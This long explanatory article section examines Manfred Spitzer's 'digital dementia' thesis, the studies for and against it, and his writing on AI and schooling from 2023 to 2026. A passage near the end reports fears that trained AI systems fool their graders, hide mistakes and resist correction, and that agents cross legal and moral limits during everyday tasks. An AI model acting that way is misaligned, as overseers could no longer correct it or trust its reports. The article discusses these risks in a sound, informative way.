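The evidence for this step is much stronger. The largest study that Spitzer uses, by Foverskov and colleagues (2020), covers 477,421 Danish men born between 1939 and 1959. The army tested their mental abilities when they were about 18. The researchers looked up each man's education at age 30 in official registers, then followed the men from age 60 for up to 17 years, using patient and prescription records to see who developed dementia.

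Dementia was 21 per cent more frequent among men with 10 to 13 years of education, and 34 per cent more frequent among those with less than 10, than among men with more than 13. Some of that gap reflects ability, because more able boys stay in education longer. When the researchers took the test results at 18 into account, the figures fell to 10 and 12 per cent but remained significant. This may overcorrect, since good schooling before 18 also improves test results, so the true effect of education could lie between the two sets of figures.

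Two other publications support Spitzer's argument. Kremen and colleagues compared American servicemen's test results at about 20 and about 62, and found that later education and demanding work explained less than 1 per cent of the differences at 62 once they accounted for the earlier result. If they are right, the early years matter most. Lövdén and colleagues reviewed the literature and concluded that education hardly changes how fast people decline but raises the level from which they decline, which almost exactly matches Spitzer's image of the mountain.

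Lost schooling could account for only a small rise in dementia. If heavy screen use pushed one pupil in ten from the highest Danish group to the lowest, a loss of more than three years of education, dementia in the whole generation would rise by at most 3.4 per cent (0.1 × 34), even with the uncorrected figure of 34 per cent. With the corrected figure, it would rise by 1.2 per cent. Across a country that would still be many patients. But Spitzer also welcomes a 2022 paper by Manwell and colleagues as a sign that his idea has entered the mainstream. They predict four to six times as many dementia patients between 2060 and 2100, whereas American health authorities expect twice as many. Lost schooling could not produce the increase they predict. Manwell and colleagues make the bolder assumption that screens impair the developing brain directly. The Danish data cannot support this because the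 men studied grew up without digital devices.

Spitzer also links screens to dementia through depression, anxiety and addiction, which he lists as risk factors. This argument depends on how strongly screen use affects mental health, one of the questions on which psychologists challenged him.

### The dispute over the evidence

The popular science magazine *Bild der Wissenschaft* reviewed *Digitale Demenz* in March 2013 under the headline "Da irrt Professor Spitzer!" ("Professor Spitzer is wrong there!"). The reviewer granted that Spitzer cited many studies, but complained that he left out contradictory ones, details that did not fit, and the researchers' own reservations. *Demente av nettet* (2015), a review in the journal of Norway's psychologists, was less negative. It found the book partly irritating and partly very interesting, and took up its point that Google is invaluable to people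 who already know a lot but disorienting to those who know little.

Markus Appel and Constanze Schreiner, then at the University of Linz, tested the charge of selective citation more systematically. For *Digitale Demenz?* (2014), published in the German psychology journal *Psychologische Rundschau*, they looked up meta-analyses on nine popular beliefs about digital media, most of them also found in Spitzer's book. Meta-analyses pool all the available studies on a question, which makes it harder to pick only the convenient ones.

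| More of this | goes with | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use | less contact with friends and family | 0.02 |
| Internet use | more loneliness | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Internet use | more depression | 0.05 |
| Internet use | more civic and political engagement | 0.07 |
| Television | more body fat in children and teenagers | 0.08 |
| Computer games | more body fat in children and teenagers | 0.13 (not significant) |
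| Violent video games | more aggressive behaviour | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0.05 means that internet use accounts for 0.25 per cent of the differences in depression. Students learned more in courses that combined online and classroom teaching than in classroom teaching alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, and about as much in purely online courses as in the classroom. However, most of the participants were adults, and the online groups had spent more time learning. Appel and Schreiner agreed with Spitzer that violent games make players more aggressive, though they noted that some meta-analyses had found smaller effects.

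Spitzer replied in the same journal in 2015 with *Über vermeintliche neue Erkenntnisse zu den Risiken und Nebenwirkungen digitaler Informationstechnik*. He argued that a selection of newer studies represented the state of knowledge better than the meta-analyses. He cited a survey by Pea and colleagues of girls aged 8 to 12 as confirmation that time with digital media displaces face-to-face meetings. He also compared the small effects with those of smoking to argue that they could still matter.

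Appel and Schreiner (2015), in *Leben in einer digitalen Welt*, replied that Pea and colleagues had themselves warned against drawing causal conclusions from their survey. Spitzer had also described the link with loneliness as significant, although its confidence interval included zero. He had reported a German study's finding that pupils in classes with notebook computers tended to be less attentive, but omitted its finding that those in the less academic school types made better progress in German. Appel and Schreiner also considered the comparison with smoking cynical.

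Appel and Schreiner were right on every point that can be checked against the studies. Spitzer's general argument about small effects is better than they allowed, because a slight harm to millions of children adds up, but it depends on first establishing that the harm is real. He was also right that their evidence was ageing. The pooled studies on social contact ended in 2003 and those on loneliness and depression in mid-2008, a year after the first iPhone, so the figures in the table are weak evidence about teenagers with smartphones. Appel and Schreiner had acknowledged this limit. None of the nine beliefs they examined was about dementia.

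In 2015 Jonathan Cohen, whose model of thought disorder Spitzer had drawn on in the 1990s, told Spitzer that he had turned from a scientist into an activist. Spitzer later admitted in an essay that the remark had hit a nerve, but said he had resisted the temptation to be only an activist. In the same essay he pointed to the tobacco industry, which had paid scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, and added that the digital lobby is many times larger and richer.

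### Older people who use computers

The first large body of data on technology and dementia itself suggests the opposite. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50. Their average age at the start was 68.7, and the longitudinal studies followed participants for an average of 6.2 years.

People who used digital technology had lower odds of cognitive impairment (odds ratio 0.42, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). If 20 in 100 non-users were impaired, for example, this ratio would mean that between 9 and 10 in 100 users were. Users also had a 26 per cent lower rate of cognitive decline over time (hazard ratio 0.74, interval 0.66 to 0.84). Both results held when Benge and Scullin accounted for income, health and signs of cognitive reserve, and when they kept only the best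 studies.

Benge and Scullin leave the direction of cause open, and healthy minds may lead to computer use rather than the reverse. People whose memory is failing often give up on passwords and menus, perhaps years before a diagnosis. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that computers cause mental decline in adults in general. Spitzer had already mentioned some evidence against that view in a footnote to his 2022 essay, which cites an American study in which sitting in front of the television raised the risk of dementia and sitting in front of a computer did not.

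This result does not refute Spitzer's argument about children. Someone aged 69 in 2015 was born in about 1946 and was in their mid-thirties when personal computers came on the market. Their schooling was long over, so screens could not have harmed it. According to UT Austin, Benge's university, the result also takes education into account, meaning that it compares people with similar schooling. But Spitzer expects the damage to come through poorer schooling, and comparing equally educated people removes that effect. This second problem will remain when today's children are old.

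A direct test would have to follow people who had smartphones as children, and a child born in 2007 won't turn 65 until 2072. Spitzer wrote in *Die Smartphone-Epidemie* that long-term results could not be available for about 50 years and that nobody needs to wait for them before worrying. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere that science has already confirmed the idea.

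### Age limits and phones in schools

Spitzer's demands go further than his evidence supports. He told Moroder that children up to 14 are best off with no digital media, and in his lecture in South Tyrol he also opposed their use in schools. In a 2018 newspaper interview he said that nobody under 18 should have a smartphone without supervision. *Digitales Unbehagen* ("Digital Unease"; Spitzer, 2020) has a chapter on a smartphone ban for children. When an official commission recommended basic computer science for German kindergartens and primary schools in September 2022, he rejected the idea in *Digitalisierung in Kindergarten und Grundschule schadet der Entwicklung, Gesundheit und Bildung*. He also rejects the usual alternative of teaching children to handle media sensibly, because he thinks "media literacy" does not exist as a general skill. In his view, telling true from false requires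 knowledge of the subject.

None of the research he cites compares one age limit with another, so the limits of 14 and 18 are his own judgement. The Canadian data support keeping screen time low for toddlers, but they cannot show that a 13-year-old should have none.

Banning phones during lessons has better support, since his strongest evidence concerns distraction. He relies mainly on Beland and Murphy (2016), who studied more than 130,000 pupils at about 90 English schools and found that exam results improved where schools banned phones. A head teacher who bans phones may tighten other rules at the same time, which could account for part of the gain. The study is also ten years old, and because it concerns exam results, it cannot show whether bans make pupils happier or reduce their screen time at home. *Herausforderungen der Digitalität* (2025), an Austrian literature review from schulpsychologie.at,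 covers more recent work on smartphone-free schools, as well as measures other than bans to counter problematic use.

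## Spitzer on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

In the 1990s Spitzer used neural networks of a few dozen units to think about psychosis. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, runs on a neural network with 175 billion connections. This network is a large language model, meaning that it learns from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow others. ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023. Spitzer responded with a book, *Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Artificial Intelligence"), which Droemer published on 2 November 2023, and with several editorials in *Nervenheilkunde*. He is much friendlier towards AI than towards screens, except where children are concerned.

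### The 2023 book

The subtitle means "Superior to humans: how AI saves and threatens us", and Spitzer believes AI does both. He explains AI through examples instead of mathematics, arguing that people can understand what a frog is without knowing the theory of evolution. The examples start with board games and go on to skin cancer, protein folding, new antibiotics, damaged cuneiform tablets and weather forecasts. Later chapters deal with racist software, the loss of truth and of homework, and swarms of military drones.

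The chapter on "brain computers" contains a small puzzle. A network has two input units and one output unit, and the output should switch on when either input is active but not when both are. No choice of weights achieves this, because if each input alone can push the output over its threshold, both together will too. The solution is to add a layer with a single unit between the inputs and the output. Both inputs still connect directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output switches on above 0.5. The middle unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are active. It then sends −2 to the output, which cancels the 1 + 1 from the inputs. By Spitzer's count, large language models have more than 100 layers.

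In the preface Spitzer declines to discuss whether AI is conscious. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that brain research would explain consciousness within 25 years, and lost in June 2023. Spitzer concludes that any debate about whether someone or something is conscious must fail as long as nobody knows what consciousness is. He thinks that whether AI has emotions depends on what the word means, and that it is false to claim only humans have intuition.

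The argument would also make it pointless for doctors to judge whether an injured patient is conscious, since they have no theory of consciousness either. Yet they have to make this judgement, and they base it on behaviour and brain activity. The judgement is uncertain without a theory, but it is not pointless. The uncertainty is greater for a chatbot, because it has learned from human writing how people describe their experiences, so its own descriptions are poor evidence.

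The last chapter, "Rescue and Threat", moves from wind turbines and earthquake prediction to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It ends with regulation, under the heading "Prinzip Verantwortung" ("The Principle of Responsibility"). This is also the title of a 1979 book by the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people must answer for the distant effects of their technology. According to stol.it, Spitzer said in his South Tyrol lecture that AI was already superior to human intelligence in many fields and could help solve great problems, but that there had to be controls.

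In an editorial later in 2023, Spitzer used an article by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman to explain why AI is difficult to regulate. An AI model is a huge set of numbers, so people can copy or steal it far more easily than a weapon. A handful of companies decide how the technology develops, and it will become harder to regulate the longer governments wait. Spitzer called these thoughts disturbing and worth considering, but he proposed no rules of his own in the editorial.

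### Luck and responsibility

Spitzer's first editorial about ChatGPT was harsher than the book. Spitzer (2023), in *ChatGPT*, told his fellow doctors that the chatbot is useless for science because it is a matter of luck whether what it writes is true. It learned from human language, which contains falsehoods, prejudices and outdated facts. It also invented scientific references. Nobody can find out why it gave a particular answer, because the answer depends on 175 billion numbers.

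He allowed for exceptions. He twice had ChatGPT describe a rose in the style of Goethe, a task in which truth hardly matters. In programming, a mistake shows up when the program runs. Researchers in Mainz and Surrey found that ChatGPT could repair 31 of 40 faulty programs, while two other AI tools managed only about half. Spitzer also saw a use for hallucinations, the made-up content that neural networks sometimes produce. Biochemists had used a neural network to invent proteins, then made them in the laboratory and confirmed that they worked. But he thought only experts could use AI in this way.

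AI's work in mathematics in 2026 fits this exception. AI has solved hundreds of very demanding mathematical problems, as Inge Hüsgen (2026) reported for the German humanist news service hpd. Computers have checked some AI-written proofs step by step against the rules of logic, and a wrong step fails such a check however unreliable the system that wrote it. These results are consistent with Spitzer's reasoning but contradict his conclusion that such systems are useless for science.

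Medicine is a harder test because no program can check a diagnosis in this way. But by October 2026 a system from Microsoft AI had outscored physicians on simulated cases, so "luck" is no longer the right word for its correct answers. Part of the objection remains, since a wrong diagnosis can sound as convincing as a right one.

Spitzer's other objection is that a machine cannot bear responsibility. Nobody can check everything before acting, so people who take a medicine or board an aircraft have to trust that others did their work properly. Scientists trust each other's papers for the same reason, and the author of a paper vouches for it. In January 2023 the journal *Nature* therefore refused to accept language models as authors. At the end of his preface, Spitzer likewise takes the blame for any errors in his book.

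This objection still applies if AI systems score better, because a doctor, a hospital or a company remains responsible when a diagnostic system is wrong. One of Spitzer's examples is an American system that helped to decide which patients to admit. Its developers had trained it on costs as a measure of need, but hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. As a result, he writes, Black patients were less than half as likely to be admitted as white patients at the same risk. The developers were responsible for choosing that measure.

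However, this is an objection to AI as an author, not as a tool. Spitzer goes further and rules out any software in science whose workings nobody can know. That is too strict, because psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without fully understanding how it works, since trials show that it is effective. *Nature*'s own rule lets researchers use language models if they disclose it.

### Dangerous people or dangerous machines?

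On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In the book Spitzer admits that extinction by a chatting robot sounds absurd. But he was disturbed by a 2022 survey in which 36 per cent of language-processing researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war this century.

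By his second editorial, Spitzer had decided that people should worry less about AI than about what humans might use it for. He quoted Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, who thinks that intelligent engineers should be able to avoid connecting AI to the red button. He was more concerned about fraud, would-be hackers who cannot program, and disinformation tailored to particular groups. People tend to believe what they see, and anyone could now fake a photograph of the Pope in a down jacket.

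Others have since made similar arguments. In an interview with hpd, *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen“* (2026), the neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg says he thinks that machines cannot become truly autonomous without roots in a physical and social environment. In Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), Sarah Spiekermann warned against crediting people like Hinton and Altman with exceptional insight just because they work closely with the models.

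Those who fear the systems themselves start from how developers train them. Developers cannot write a goal directly into a neural network, so they reward behaviour that scores well. A system can score well by doing what they want or by fooling the people and programs that grade it. A system that learns to fool them may also learn to hide its mistakes and resist correction, which will be harder to notice as systems become more capable. Spiekermann acknowledged in Profil that Hinton has warned urgently of an AI that makes itself independent.

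There is already evidence of a milder problem. Hüsgen noted in October 2026 that AI models have carried out everyday tasks in ways that cross legal and moral limits. Springer's column *Moral für Maschinen*, in the science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, also discusses autonomous agents that go too far.

Such behaviour does not show that AI systems have turned against people. But Wachter's advice about the red button assumes that engineers can decide in advance what a system will be able to do, which is harder when the system works out for itself how to reach a goal. The behaviour is also not misuse if the user only wanted an everyday task done. Spitzer's position was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, which could do little except produce text, but it is less convincing for agents that act on their own.

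### How a wrong answer becomes a belief

The danger Spitzer describes in most detail can arise without anyone intending harm. He takes it from a 2023 *Science* article by Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Abeba Birhane, a computer scientist at the Mozilla Foundation.

Its starting point is that people readily treat things as persons. In the 1940s the psychologist Fritz Heider showed volunteers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. Most described a man threatening a woman while another man tried to protect her. Later, Clifford Nass at Stanford asked people to rate a computer's performance. They rated it higher when they answered on that same computer than when they used paper or another machine, as if they did not want to be rude to it. Spitzer adds that half a million people have told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that they love it.

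A chatbot can then plant a false belief in the following way:

1. Someone asks it a question because they are unsure and curious.
2. The answer sounds confident. The user takes the chatbot for an expert and, because it is only a machine, for an unbiased one.
3. The answer settles the matter for the user, who is no longer curious and stops looking.
4. The answer becomes part of what the user already knows and affects how they judge later information. A correction now carries less weight than it would have done at the start.

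Models pass on prejudices in the same way as errors. The prejudices can come from the training material or, if the service adapts to its users, from the user. Large amounts of AI-generated text also end up on the internet and become training material for the next models, which amplifies the same distortions. Kidd and Birhane expected children to be especially vulnerable, because they are more inclined to see technology as human and have less knowledge to help them recognize a wrong answer.

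Each step is plausible, and earlier experiments on curiosity support the third. But Kidd and Birhane made an argument and did not test how chatbots affect people's beliefs. They called for research on children because little was known. Spitzer made stronger claims, writing that AI helps conspiracy theories to survive for ever and that readers could find in *Science* how dangerous language models in schools are.

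The same journal published evidence against the first of these claims a year later. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a language model argue with more than 2,000 Americans against conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The study shows that a chatbot can also loosen a fixed belief, but it does not refute the whole mechanism, because the participants had not learned their theories from a chatbot.

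### Experts and learners

In his interview with Moroder, Spitzer explained most clearly whom he thinks AI helps. The interview is undated but is probably from about September 2024. Moroder was vice-president of South Tyrol's Alzheimer association, and the interview covers AI and dementia, which stol.it reports was also the topic of the association's World Alzheimer's Day event that year.

Spitzer told Moroder that AI is a tool that can help experts work better. But he said that people who want to learn to think have to do their own thinking, just as people who want to learn the violin or football have to play rather than watch others play.

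Spitzer expects AI to improve every part of medicine. Most brain scanners already come with software that supplies a report with the image, and the radiologist only has to review the report. He also imagined an AI talking to a new patient for two or three hours and then giving the doctor a summary of a few sentences. With the right training, such an AI could have a billion hours of clinical experience. The radiologist can compare the report with the image, but a doctor who sees only the summary cannot tell what is missing from it. It is also unclear how young radiologists will become experts if software writes the reports from their first day.

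Spitzer wants no AI at all in schools, where almost everyone is a learner. In *KI in der Schule*, Spitzer (2025) attacked the commission of scientists that advises Germany's education ministers. In 2023 the commission had recommended largely avoiding language models in primary school but considering them as a regular writing aid from year 8, expecting them to stimulate pupils' thinking and encourage them to work together. Spitzer objected that it gave no evidence for these benefits. He argued that pupils who let ChatGPT write their essays also let it do the thinking, because writing a thought down is itself a way of thinking. He compared using AI in school to bringing cars into sports lessons.

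He easily showed that students use AI to avoid work. In a British survey of 1,041 undergraduates, 92 per cent used it, up from 66 per cent a year earlier, and almost a fifth had put AI-generated text directly into their assignments. American universities have gone back to handwritten exams, and sales of the blue exam booklets rose by 80 per cent at Berkeley.

The effect on learning is harder to establish. Spitzer relies on three studies:

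- Michael Gerlich of the SBS Swiss Business School surveyed and interviewed 666 people. Those who used AI more often did worse on critical thinking, and younger participants depended on it more.
- Researchers in Munich and Augsburg randomly assigned 91 students to ChatGPT or Google to find out about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The ChatGPT group found the task less demanding, but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations.
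- Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of students writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Connections between brain regions were strongest without help and weakest with ChatGPT. Afterwards 83.3 per cent of those who had written unaided could quote from their own essay, but nobody in the ChatGPT group could do so correctly.

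Gerlich's result is a correlation, which may arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. The other two studies are experiments, so they are better evidence that AI caused the difference. Spitzer concedes that the MIT study was small and still under review. The brain recordings are also easy to overinterpret. In the Swiss newspaper article *Wie die künstliche Intelligenz das Denken verändert*, one interviewee objects that writing by hand also takes more brain activity than typing, yet hardly anyone would give up the keyboard. The failure to remember the essay is more worrying. But none of the three studies tested AI use in a school lesson, where a teacher decides what the AI may do.

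Spitzer does not discuss a Harvard experiment with contrary results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students study one topic in class and another with an AI tutor. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had instructed the tutor to go one step at a time and not to give away the solution. They tested the students straight afterwards, so the study cannot show how much they remembered months later, and results from Harvard students may not apply to typical 14-year-olds. Still, the experiment undermines Spitzer's claim that AI harms learning in general. A tutor that makes students do the work meets his own condition for learning, much like the fractions software his group tested in 2014.

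Spitzer nevertheless concluded that schools must not use AI, though they should teach pupils about it and prevent its misuse. His evidence justifies a narrower rule against pupils handing in work done by a chatbot. Gerlich is more cautious, and told the Swiss newspaper that AI is highly problematic for people who have not yet learned to think critically. Optimists interviewed for Watson's *Macht Künstliche Intelligenz unsere Kinder dumm?* (2025) compare AI to the pocket calculator, which did not stop standards in mathematics from rising, but Kosmyna replies that nobody talks to a calculator about their feelings.

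By 2026, the debate had moved partly towards Spitzer's position. Deutschlandfunk's *Wissenschaftler warnen* (2026) reports on researchers who fear that mental abilities will decline if people leave reading and thinking to AI. In News4teachers' *Alle reden über mehr "KI-Kompetenz" in der Schule* (2026), an education researcher criticises the idea of "AI competence", much as Spitzer had criticised "media literacy". Ringendahl's *„Dolchstoß fürs Denken“* (2026) reports that Norway, long a pioneer of digital schooling, is banning AI from its schools, while Germany has chosen a different course. Enkelejda Kasneci, who directs a centre for educational technology in Munich, sees opportunities in AI as well as risks. But in the TUM Center for Educational Technologies' *Between Hype and Reality* (2026), Kasneci says that AI has changed everyday school life less than the public debate suggests, partly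 because many schools still lack the digital infrastructure.
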